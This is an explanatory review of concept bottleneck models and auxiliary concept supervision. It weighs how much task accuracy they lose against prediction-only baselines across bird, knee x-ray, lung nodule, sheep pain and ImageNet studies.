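# Training neural networks to predict and explain together: when concept supervision costs little accuracy

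## What is concept supervision, and what is its accuracy measured against?

Concept supervision trains a neural network to predict, alongside its main task, properties of the input that people have named. A network that identifies birds also learns to predict whether the wings are black and whether the beak is curved. A network that grades arthritis from knee x-rays also learns to predict how developed any bone spurs are. The aim is for the model to give reasons for its predictions that a birdwatcher or a radiologist would recognise. Most of the research concerns one design, the concept bottleneck model. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on it, two from 2020 and fifty from 2025, and found that over 80% dealt only with images. A long-standing worry is that a network trained to explain itself will predict less accurately.

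An ordinary image classifier has two parts. The backbone, usually a deep network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. An output layer turns the features into a score for each possible label. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a single quantity, the task loss, which measures how far the predicted labels are from the correct ones. This procedure doesn't require any individual feature to correspond to something a person could name.

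Concept supervision adds concept labels to the usual task labels. A concept is a property that people can name and check, and a concept label records whether, or how strongly, it is present. For a photograph of a crow, the task label is the species, and one concept label is a 1 for "black wings". For a knee x-ray, the task label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the radiologists' standard scale for the severity of osteoarthritis, and one concept label is a grade for bone spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone. For the bird photographs, task accuracy is how often the model gets the species right, and concept accuracy is how often it gets each concept right, averaged over all concepts. Because the x-ray labels are grades, researchers usually report the typical size of the error (root mean squared error) for them, and lower is better.

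Concept accuracies tend to look high partly because most concepts are absent from any given example. In the standard bird data, absent concepts outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time.

### Where the concepts sit in the network

The lightest change leaves the classifier as it is and adds a second output that predicts concepts from the backbone's features. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) builds this auxiliary concept branch from a single extra layer. During training, the concept loss shapes the shared features, so it can affect the label prediction indirectly. At test time, the label doesn't depend on the concept output, so if a user overwrites the value for "black wings", the predicted species stays the same. Sarkar and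 colleagues tried to keep the two outputs consistent by adding a second classifier that predicts the label from the concepts alone, and a loss that penalises differences between its predictions and the main classifier's. The task accuracy they report still comes from the main classifier, which uses the backbone's features directly.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead predicts the label from the concepts. The method can adapt any end-to-end network (one that goes straight from input to label) by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. Let g be the network up to and including that layer, and f the rest. The network computes concept values ĉ = g(x) from the image x, then a label ŷ = f(ĉ) from those values alone. Changing a concept value can therefore change the prediction, and does if f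 gives that concept enough weight. An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the prediction. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can set that value to zero and see how the predicted grade changes.

If the labelled concepts leave out something the task needs, the bottleneck gives f no proper way to get it. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, widened the layer for this reason. Their bird model has 256 units, of which 112 have concept labels and 144 are unsupervised, and it predicts from all 256. This design is also called a partial concept bottleneck, and *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) gives a compact linear version of it. Let the middle layer be Bx and the prediction ABx. A full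 bottleneck requires every entry of Bx to match a concept label, whereas a partial one splits B into two blocks, B₁ and B₂, and requires only B₂x to match.

Intervening on a partial bottleneck does affect the prediction, but the result is harder to interpret. A user who corrects "black wings" does not change the unsupervised units, which may still carry evidence about the wings that favours the old answer. Koh and colleagues made this objection to any side channel from the input to the label. Interventions are even harder to interpret in Sawada and Nakamura's model, which also computes the weights on the units from each image's features, so the image influences the prediction a second time.

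### One loss, three ways to fit the two halves

In joint training, a single optimisation fits the concepts and the task together. For one training example with k concepts, the quantity to minimise is

total loss = task loss(ŷ, y) + λ × [concept loss(ĉ₁, c₁) + … + concept loss(ĉₖ, cₖ)]

and training sums this over all examples. The first term compares the predicted label ŷ with the true label y. Each term in the bracket compares one predicted concept with its concept label. For yes-or-no concepts the usual measure is cross-entropy, which punishes confident wrong answers most heavily; for graded concepts it is the squared error. The loss weight λ sets how much the concepts count against the task. An auxiliary branch uses the same sum, except that ŷ comes from the backbone's own path.

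The size of λ means little by itself, because λ multiplies the sum of the concept losses, which grows with the number of concepts. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for x-rays, a hundredfold difference. But the bird model has 112 concepts, so its weighted concept losses add up to 1.12 times the average concept loss, while those of the x-ray model, which has ten concepts, add up to ten times the average. The difference in emphasis is therefore about ninefold, before accounting for the different loss functions. Sawada and Nakamura, who used squared error on the same 112 bird concepts, searched values of λ from 0.1 to 3. Comparing λ across papers is mostly uninformative unless the papers define and add up their losses in the same way.

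A bottleneck does not have to learn both halves at once. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- *Independent training* fits g to predict concepts from images and, separately, fits f to predict labels from the true concept labels. The two halves meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's imperfect predictions.
- *Sequential training* fits g first and freezes it, then fits f on the concept values that g actually produces. This lets f adapt to g's habitual mistakes.
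- *Joint training* minimises the sum above over f and g together. The task loss now flows back through the concept units into g, so the network can bend its version of a concept if that helps the label.

The joint procedure has two familiar limiting cases. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, leaving an ordinary network with a rather narrow middle layer. As λ becomes very large, training fits g to the concept labels regardless of the task and fits f to the task using g's outputs, which is sequential training. Values of λ in between determine how much concept accuracy to give up for task accuracy, if the two conflict at all.

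The freedom that joint training gives the concept units raises concern about leakage, which is task information that the concept outputs carry beyond what the named concepts mean. For example, a "black wings" score of 0.83 rather than 0.91 could help encode the species. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of supervised concept learning. Leakage can also occur without joint training. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, f receives a graded score for each concept rather than a yes or no, and that score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present.

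### The birds and the knees

Two datasets recur throughout this literature, and their concept labels differ in ways that affect almost every result.

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) presents a dataset, usually called CUB, of 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, marked the attributes for every photograph.

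These raw labels are noisy because each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. The resulting concept labels are class-level, meaning all photographs of a species share them.

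The vote removes some real variation along with the noise. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the class-level labels with the original per-photograph ones and found agreement on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only annotations that workers had marked as definite raised this to only about 84%, so unsure workers are not the main cause of the disagreement. Photographs of the same species can differ because legs are often out of view and, in many species, the sexes differ in plumage. Class-level labels also allow a shortcut, since a model that has recognised the species can in principle predict all 112 concepts without examining the bird's individual parts.

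The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point is one knee at one visit, and put all of a patient's images in the same set (training, validation or test). The concept labels are instance-level, meaning that radiologists graded each knee separately, so two knees with the same overall severity can have different concepts. The ten concepts cover bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone (sclerosis) in different parts of the knee. Koh and colleagues started with 18 concepts and dropped eight, including cysts and calcification, that were absent from at least 95% of the training images. Including such rare concepts had made the severity predictions worse.

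The OAI labels also have gaps. For most of the concepts, radiologists graded only participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zeros for everyone else. The concepts then could no longer distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades and predicted four levels instead of five. The merge is sensible, but it removes a distinction that the concept labels could not have supported. The remaining task suits concepts unusually well, because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. The 112 bird attributes have no comparable official role in determining species.

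### The prediction-only baseline

Researchers were making predictions through named properties before they used deep networks to do it. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "smiling" and "wearing hat", then compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. This method reached 83.62% accuracy on the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark, and 85.29% with added scores for resemblance to particular reference faces. Both figures beat all previously published results. In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used 85 attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which the system had no training images.

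End-to-end networks soon overtook this approach. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35% accuracy on the same face benchmark with a deep network that learned its own features. According to Koh and colleagues, the belief that a model must give up accuracy to reason through concepts dates from this period. The history is weak evidence for that belief. DeepFace dropped the 2009 system's trait names, but it also replaced hand-designed image features with a deep network and trained on four million labelled faces. At least one of those other changes probably mattered more.

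To isolate the effect of the concepts, the prediction-only baseline uses the same backbone and task labels but has no concept loss or concept layer. Koh and colleagues trained two versions. Their "standard" model keeps the narrow layer of k units but drops the concept loss, and a second control drops the narrow layer as well. The two performed about equally on both datasets, so the narrow layer alone did not hurt performance there.

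The choice of backbone can easily affect accuracy more than concept supervision does. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the same bottleneck trained for 100 epochs on CUB reached 70.8% task accuracy with an Inception backbone and 68.3% with a ResNet-18, at nearly the same concept accuracy. Caltech also warns on its dataset page that CUB images overlap with ImageNet, on which most of these backbones are pretrained, so a backbone may have been pretrained on some of the test images. This should have little effect on comparisons between models with the same pretrained backbone, but it may distort comparisons across papers.

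The data must also match. Sarkar and colleagues report 6,033 images in their bird dataset, about half the number in the 2011 release, so comparing their results with anyone else's is risky. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) had to rerun a competing method on the official CUB split because the random split used in that method's original paper could let test images influence model selection.

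Equal tuning is harder to check from outside. A joint model has a setting, λ, that the baseline lacks. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy among models that kept their concept accuracy high, which gave the concept model a few extra chances to do well. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes a more deliberate attempt at balance, in which every model had a similar tuning budget and a similar number of parameters, including a plain network and a bottleneck with up to 200 unsupervised units. But the concept models were selected for doing well both with and without interventions, while the plain network, which does not allow interventions, was selected on task accuracy alone. This probably makes the concept models' accuracy without interventions look slightly lower than it could be.

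Training the same network twice from different random starting points gives different accuracies. For Koh and colleagues' standard bird model, two standard deviations of the error rate across starting points came to 0.8 percentage points. A half-point gap between two single runs on CUB is therefore not evidence that concept supervision lowers or raises accuracy.

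## How much accuracy does a concept bottleneck cost when every concept is labelled?

In the first controlled comparison, Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck predicted severity from the knee x-rays slightly better than the same network trained without concepts. On the bird photographs, it identified the species less accurately, by two to seven percentage points depending on the training procedure.

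Both networks started from ImageNet weights. For the knees, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers of a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and used a three-layer network to turn the ten predicted concepts into a grade. They treated the grade as a number from 0 to 3, so the error is how many grades a prediction is typically off by. For the birds, they fine-tuned an Inception-v3 network and used a single linear layer to predict the species from the 112 concept scores. The table gives their test errors, with two standard deviations across random starting points.

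| Training | Knee severity (RMSE, in grades) | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only baseline | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% ± 0.8 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3% ± 0.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% ± 1.2 |

The knee improvement is small, about 5%, but for joint and sequential training it is well outside the variation between runs. The independent bottleneck's results varied so much between runs that they are compatible with no gain.

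On the bird task, the joint model is 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, so it misidentifies about 14% more birds. That gap is three times the baseline's two-standard-deviation spread. The sequential model makes about 39% more mistakes than the baseline. Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as comparable to the baseline and write that overall they see no trade-off between task and concept accuracy, which is generous for the bird results.

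### Why the knees gained and the birds lost

The knee concept labels contain information that the grade leaves out. Two knees can both be grade 2, one with large bone spurs on the inner side and the other with a narrowed joint space on the outer side. The concept labels distinguish them, so the network gets ten extra facts about each x-ray. The bird labels are class-level, so the species determines all 112 concepts. The concept loss can teach the network which species resemble each other, but it adds no information about the individual photograph.

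Predicting the answer from the concepts is also easier for the knees, because radiologists grade by the same features and there are only four grades, whereas the bird model has to distinguish 200 species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a fully correct list of attributes can identify the species, but the predicted lists contain mistakes. The sequential model's concept error of 3.4% over 112 concepts comes to nearly four wrong attributes per photograph. That can easily be enough to select the wrong species when a bird has several close relatives in the dataset.

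This account fits both results, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Koh and colleagues also sketched a linear-regression analysis in which bottlenecks do best when there are few concepts and little noise in them.

Labelling concepts for each photograph instead of each class can lower task accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues retrained the joint bird bottleneck with a ResNet-18, it reached 72.6% task accuracy with class-level labels and 58.2% with the original per-photograph labels. A prediction-only baseline doesn't use concept labels, so its accuracy would stay the same, and switching to per-photograph labels would add about 14 points to the accuracy lost by using the bottleneck. The usual bird result therefore depends on the majority vote, which makes the concepts much easier to learn.

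### Training order, loss weight and logits

On the birds, joint training recovered 4.4 of the 6.8 points that sequential training lost. Although the task loss can alter the concepts in joint training, the joint model's concept error was slightly lower than the sequential model's, at 3.1% against 3.4%. Perhaps the task loss mostly changed the concept scores without moving many of them across the threshold between "absent" and "present", which average concept accuracy would not detect. On the knees, joint training gained nothing over sequential training, and its concept error was if anything slightly higher (0.543 against 0.527).

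Koh and colleagues also trained joint models with different values of the loss weight λ and plotted task error against concept error. There was almost no trade-off between the two errors for the knees, because the same models did well on both. The birds showed a visible trade-off, and joint models with a low enough λ had lower task error.

For the birds, λ is 0.01 for each of 112 concepts, so the concept losses have a total weight of about 1.12. At the start of training, a network guessing evenly among 200 species has a cross-entropy of ln 200, or about 5.3. Guessing 50% for every concept gives an average concept loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, which becomes 0.78 when multiplied by 1.12. The concepts therefore make up roughly an eighth of the initial loss. The real share differs somewhat because Koh and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare cases where a concept is present. If someone used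 λ = 0.01 in code that averages the concept losses instead of adding them, the concepts' share would fall to about a thousandth, and the result would be close to an ordinary classifier.

On the knee data, λ = 1 puts far more emphasis on the concepts. Koh and colleagues rescaled each of the ten concepts to have a variance of one, so a network that always predicted the average would have a total squared error of about 10. The trained joint model's test errors imply a concept loss of about 2.9 (ten times 0.543 squared) and a task loss of about 0.17 (0.418 squared). Because the concept term was about 17 times larger, joint training was probably close to sequential training, which may be why both ended with a task error of 0.418. Lowering λ to 0.01 produced concept values that no longer matched their labels well, and replacing them with the true values then made the predictions slightly worse.

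The accuracy gap on the bird task also depends on whether the final layer reads logits or probabilities. For each concept, the network first computes a logit, an unbounded score, and then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). Koh and colleagues passed the logits to the final layer in their main bird models. When they trained a joint model with the same λ but passed the probabilities instead, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, which doubled the gap to the baseline.

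The sigmoid compresses large scores, turning logits of 4 and 8 into probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997. This nearly removes a difference that a linear layer could easily use. Koh and colleagues suspect that the compression makes optimisation harder. The sizes of the logits may also help to identify the species in ways largely unrelated to the named attributes, in which case the probability model gives a fairer estimate of the accuracy the concepts can support. The error rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Interventions worked better on the probability model, where a user can set a concept directly to 0 or 1.

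### Fewer x-rays, but more labels

Koh and colleagues also retrained their knee x-ray models on random subsets of the data. They found that a sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the x-rays (about 5,300 of 21,340) performed about as well as the baseline trained on all of them.

The concept bottleneck model needs fewer images than the baseline but more labels. Each x-ray in its smaller training set has ten concept values and a grade, for a total of nearly 59,000 labels, while the baseline uses 21,340 grades. Many of the concept values are zeros that nobody assessed individually, so the radiologists did less work than assessing that many labels would take. The trade is still attractive when images are scarce. Koh and colleagues give the example of a scan that requires an invasive or expensive procedure, where a doctor already looking at the image can record a few more findings with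 little extra work.

There was no comparable saving in data for the birds. The joint bottleneck and the baseline were more accurate than the other two bottlenecks at every dataset size, and the joint model was slightly ahead of the baseline when there were few photographs. The bottleneck's lower accuracy on the full bird dataset may therefore be partly due to the baseline having enough data to pull ahead. However, Koh and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the full datasets, so neither kind of model was at its best on the small ones.

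### Lungs, hearts and polyps

Two datasets from 2020 are a narrow basis for a general estimate. Several medical studies from 2026 compare a bottleneck with a baseline trained under the same conditions, and they report anything from no measurable loss in accuracy to a large one.

The most informative of them varies the backbone while keeping the data fixed. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) classified 764 lung nodules from CT scans of 348 patients as malignant or benign. Their six concepts are radiologists' ratings of features such as spiculation (spiky edges), lobulation and texture. They trained three kinds of network with and without a bottleneck, using the same patient splits, random seeds and optimiser. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

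With a convolutional network, the bottleneck lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.845, and the loss was statistically significant for all three seeds. With Mamba, a network that reads image patches in sequence, AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.843. With a vision transformer, which compares all the patches with each other, it fell only from 0.876 to 0.873, but this average change is small because gains and losses across seeds partly cancelled out. The bottleneck raised AUROC by 0.028 for one seed and lowered it by 0.013 and 0.026 for the other two.

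The three bottlenecks ended up within 0.03 of each other, and much of the variation in accuracy loss comes from differences in how well the unrestricted networks performed. The convolutional network apparently used information in the scans that the predicted ratings did not capture. Better concept predictions might not recover all of it. When Parveen and Zia replaced all six predicted concepts in their main Mamba bottleneck with the radiologists' own ratings, average AUROC rose only to 0.890, still below the convolutional baseline. This suggests that the six ratings leave out part of what the image shows about malignancy, although 0.890 is not a strict ceiling because they had fitted the final layer to predicted ratings rather than true ones.

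The training procedure probably adds to the accuracy loss here. Parveen and Zia fitted the final layer after the rest of the network and gave it probabilities as input, and both choices raised the error on the birds. Before the experiments, they predicted that the bottleneck would lower accuracy by at most 0.02 with the Mamba backbone, and by less than with the other backbones. The loss was about 0.026, smaller than with the convolutional network but larger than with the transformer.

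The accuracy loss was smaller in a study of breast imaging. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) compared a jointly trained bottleneck with a black-box model on the same backbone, for masses and calcifications in mammograms. The bottleneck's diagnostic accuracy was close to the black box's whether it used all of the concept labels or none. This suggests that the architecture itself loses little accuracy, but it also means the diagnosis did not depend much on whether the concepts were right.

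For colon polyps, *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports a macro F1-score (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight) of 95.20% for the bottleneck and 94.97% for an EfficientNet-B3 baseline trained the same way. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.62 points worse to 3.08 points better for the bottleneck. This range includes a loss as large as the one on the birds, so the bottleneck had no measurable cost in accuracy, but a cost can't be ruled out.

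Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, can be calculated exactly from two concepts, the ventricle's largest and smallest volumes. It is the difference between them divided by the largest. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, built a bottleneck that estimates the two volumes from ultrasound video and applies this formula. On 1,276 held-out studies, its mean absolute error was 6.89, against 7.13 for a network that predicted ejection fraction directly. As with the knees, the bottleneck matched or slightly beat the baseline on a task that experts define in terms of the concepts.

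Even then, the concept predictions have to be good. In *Knee-xRAI*, Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) graded x-rays from the same knee study that Koh and colleagues used, but had specialists label the individual findings on only 400 to 500 images. A classifier that used only the measured findings reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.629. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises large grading mistakes most. A second model that combined the findings with the image itself reached 0.844. There is no image-only baseline, so the difference doesn't show how much accuracy a bottleneck loses. The weak point is probably the measurements, since agreement with the specialists on bone spurs averaged only 0.38 across four sites. Irfan and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited summary of findings, not to interpretability itself. They also kept all five severity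 grades, including the distinction between grades 0 and 1 that Koh and colleagues had removed.

### Pain in sheep: the layer or the labels?

A study of sheep lets us separate the drop in accuracy caused by the narrow layer from the drop caused by the concept loss. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, predicted three levels of pain from 484 photographs of sheep faces. Their eight concepts come from a clinical scale and describe the ears, eyes and nose, for example "ear rotated" or "eye partly closed". Annotators had labelled these states separately for each part of the face.

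The main measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance. A model that always answered "no pain" would be right 69% of the time and have a κ of 0. In five-fold cross-validation with matched training, the results were:

- *Plain encoder*, which gives no explanation: κ = 0.609, accuracy 83.1%.
- *Residual-attention model*, which adds text descriptions of the clinical signs to the image features: κ = 0.578, accuracy 81.4%.
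- *Concept bottleneck*, which predicts pain from the eight concepts alone: κ = 0.524, accuracy 80.4%.

The residual-attention model's explanations had almost no connection to its predictions. Removing a clinical description changed its output score by about 0.0001. The practical choice is therefore between the plain encoder and the bottleneck, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán estimate that choosing the interpretable bottleneck lowers κ by about 0.05 to 0.09. The size of this gap is quite uncertain because the standard deviations across folds are 0.046 for the encoder and 0.077 for the bottleneck, and only 24 photographs show severe pain.

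The comparison also mixes two changes, because the bottleneck model lets neighbouring parts of the face exchange information before it scores the concepts, and the plain encoder does not. Other runs in the same study are more closely matched. Among models with this exchange, κ fell from 0.595 without the bottleneck (and without the text descriptions) to 0.524 with it, a drop of 0.07. Among models without the exchange, κ fell from 0.609 to 0.446, a drop of 0.16. The exchange helps the bottleneck model predict pain but lowers its concept accuracy from 91.1% to 80.1%, probably because the score for an eye starts to reflect the rest of the face.

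Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then kept the bottleneck and removed the concept loss. Agreement on pain hardly changed, at 0.528 against 0.524, while concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%. So in this study the concept labels had almost no effect on agreement, and the drop in agreement came from forcing the decision through eight numbers. With the birds, by contrast, narrowing the layer to 112 units made no difference by itself, and the error rose only when those units had to match the concepts. The width of the layer can be the main constraint when there are few concepts, but what the units have to represent seems to matter more when there are many.

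### Learning from an opaque teacher

If the bottleneck is less accurate than an unrestricted model, one remedy is to train it to imitate that model, which is called distillation. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applied distillation to large image collections with no human concept labels. Instead, a vision-language model gave every image a value for every concept by scoring how well the concept's phrase matched the image. GPT-3 wrote the phrases for most of the datasets.

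Their procedure starts from a fixed backbone and has three steps. They first train the teacher, a single linear layer that predicts the class directly from the backbone's features. It also serves as the prediction-only baseline. They next train a small two-layer network to turn the same features into concept values that match the vision-language model's scores. Finally, they train the bottleneck's last layer to predict the class from the concept values, using the loss

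α × (cross-entropy with the true label + penalty on the weights) + β × T² × (mismatch with the teacher's softened predictions)

The penalty encourages the layer to use few concepts. The numbers α and β set the balance between the true labels and the teacher, and the temperature T softens both models' predictions before they are compared. Suppose the teacher's scores are 6 for "sports car", 4 for "convertible" and 0 for "teapot". The usual conversion gives probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Dividing the scores by T = 2 first gives 71%, 26% and 3.5%. The last layer can learn more from each image with these softened predictions than with the true label "sports car" alone, because they also show that "convertible" was a reasonable second choice.

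Distillation closed about a third of the accuracy gap with the teacher on ImageNet100, which has 100 object classes, raising accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47% against the teacher's 91.30%. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, it closed about an eighth of the gap, raising accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44% against the teacher's 47.33%. Distillation can help the last layer make better use of the concept values, but it can't add information that those values lack.

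Making the steps from features to concepts and from concepts to classes both linear is a simpler change that closes more of the gap, but it lets the model ignore what the concepts mean, because the two steps combine into one linear map from features to classes. Tapli and colleagues found that linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 even when the concepts were random strings of letters. In their ablation, the linear version reached 87.96% without distillation and 90.37% with it, compared with 82.27% and 85.56% for the non-linear version. They recommend the non-linear version despite its lower accuracy, which fell by roughly 25 points when they replaced the real concepts with random ones.

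The choice of models made an even larger difference than distillation. The next table shows the teacher's accuracy on ImageNet100 for four backbones, and how many percentage points lower the bottleneck's accuracy was when each of four vision-language models supplied the concept scores.

| Backbone | Teacher's accuracy | Gap with CLIP | Gap with SAIL | Gap with FLAIR | Gap with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
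| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 2.14 | 5.74 | 4.30 | 1.18 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 0.50 | 3.44 | 3.04 | 0.98 |
| Franca | 94.10% | 0.44 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 0.42 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 0.72 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 0.42 |

With SigLIP the gap is at most 1.2 points, and with the two strongest backbones it is about 0.4. Tapli and colleagues ran the random-strings test with SAIL, which has the largest gap for all four backbones. They also measured how sharply each vision-language model's scores single out a few concepts for an image, where lower values are better. SAIL's value was 3.66 for real concepts and 4.57 for random strings, while SigLIP's values were almost the same, 4.49 and 4.52. The combinations with the smallest gaps may therefore get some of their accuracy from information that has little to do with the phrases. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need checking for leakage.

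They also report 86.73% on CUB, 92.50% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 kinds of object), 54.64% on Places365 and 81.56% on the full ImageNet, using the best combination for each dataset. These figures beat two earlier bottleneck methods in every available comparison except one on ImageNet, where the better of the two reached 83.97%. But the earlier papers chose their own backbones, and on Places365 the stronger models alone raised the distilled bottleneck's accuracy from 35.44% to 54.64%, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method itself.

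*AnyBottle* (2026) points out a further limit of imitation for its own teacher-trained bottleneck. The bottleneck is trained to match the teacher's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is correct, so a perfect match would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

### The comparisons side by side

The table below lists the comparisons that report numbers for a prediction-only baseline. The measures vary, so the size of a difference can be compared only between rows that use the same measure. Lower values are better in the knee, bird and heart rows.

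| Dataset and measure | Concept type | Baseline | Bottleneck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays, RMSE | 10 radiologists' grades, instance-level | 0.441 | 0.418 (joint) | 0.023 better |
| Birds, error rate | 112 yes-or-no attributes, class-level | 17.5% | 19.9% (joint) | 2.4 points worse |
| Lung nodules, AUROC, convolutional network | 6 radiologists' ratings, instance-level | 0.9079 | 0.8454 | 0.0625 worse |
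| Lung nodules, AUROC, Mamba | as above | 0.8692 | 0.8428 | 0.0264 worse |
| Lung nodules, AUROC, vision transformer | as above | 0.8760 | 0.8725 | 0.0035 worse |
| Heart ultrasound, mean absolute error | 2 volumes that determine the answer | 7.13 | 6.89 | 0.24 better |
| Polyps, macro F1 | concepts aligned with a vision-language model | 94.97% | 95.20% | 0.23 points better, within noise |
| Sheep pain, κ | 8 facial states, labelled per region | 0.609 | 0.524 | 0.085 worse |
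| ImageNet100, accuracy, ResNet-50 | machine-scored phrases | 91.30% | 85.47% (distilled) | 5.83 points worse |
| Places365, accuracy, ResNet-50 | machine-scored phrases | 47.33% | 35.44% (distilled) | 11.89 points worse |

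## How much does it cost when concepts are only an auxiliary branch?

Predicting concepts alongside the label, rather than before it, usually lowers accuracy slightly or not at all, and sometimes raises it. Koh and colleagues tested this with a control called the multitask model. They kept their prediction-only networks, added a loss for predicting the concepts from the last layer's activations, and tried several weights for that loss. The networks still predicted the label through their original path. The table gives test errors with two standard deviations across random starting points.

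| Training | Bird species (error rate) | Knee severity (RMSE, in grades) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only baseline | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Baseline without the narrow layer | 17.3% ± 0.3 | 0.443 ± 0.008 |
| Auxiliary concept branch | 16.2% ± 0.2 | 0.425 ± 0.010 |

The branch lowered the bird error by 1.3 percentage points, which means about 7% fewer misidentified birds. This difference is outside the variation between runs. On the knees, the error fell by about 4%, and the ranges with and without the branch just touch. The joint bottleneck, trained on the same birds and concept labels, raised the error by 2.4 points. That increase therefore probably came from having to predict the species through the concepts rather than from having to learn them.

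Koh and colleagues say only that the multitask results are comparable to the others. They left the model out of later experiments because it does not support interventions. As with the joint bottleneck, the search over weights gave the multitask model a slight advantage over the baseline.

Koh and colleagues found that concepts were predicted less accurately from a finished network than by bottlenecks trained with a concept loss. They used linear probes, which are single layers trained to read concepts from a network's existing features. On the bird dataset, the probes got 9.3% of concepts wrong, against 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottlenecks. On the knee dataset, their concept error was 0.68, against about 0.53. Ordinary training evidently does not leave these concepts easy to read, so the concept loss has to change the features. Koh and colleagues give no concept errors for the multitask models,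 so it is unclear how much of the gap an auxiliary branch closes.

### Concept heads beside a diagnosis

Medical imaging suits this design because radiologists already record visual findings alongside a diagnosis. In *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task*, Shimaya (2026) trained a network to find malignant masses in mammograms and highly suspicious nodules in lung CT scans, with and without extra outputs for visual findings. The measure is average precision, which is higher when the network ranks true malignant findings above false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough.

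| Images | Predicted alongside the diagnosis | Average precision | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | nothing (baseline) | 60.5 | |
| | shape | 59.2 | −1.3 |
| | margin | 63.2 | +2.7 |
| | distortion | 62.3 | +1.8 |
| | radiologist's assessment score | 62.4 | +1.9 |
| | margin, distortion and assessment | 64.6 | +4.1 |
| Lung CT | nothing (baseline) | 56.6 | |
| | calcification | 55.6 | −1.0 |
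| | margin | 54.9 | −1.7 |
| | lobulation | 57.4 | +0.8 |
| | spiculation | 58.1 | +1.5 |
| | texture | 57.4 | +0.8 |

Seven of the ten models beat their baseline. The test sets have only 361 and 398 images, and Shimaya doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so most of these differences could be noise. The assessment score is the radiologist's overall rating of how suspicious the mass looks (BI-RADS), so it is closer to a second copy of the diagnosis than to a visual property. Shimaya suggests that shape did not help because it is only weakly related to malignancy in mammograms. The network had learned to predict shape to some extent, so a failure to learn it doesn't explain the result.

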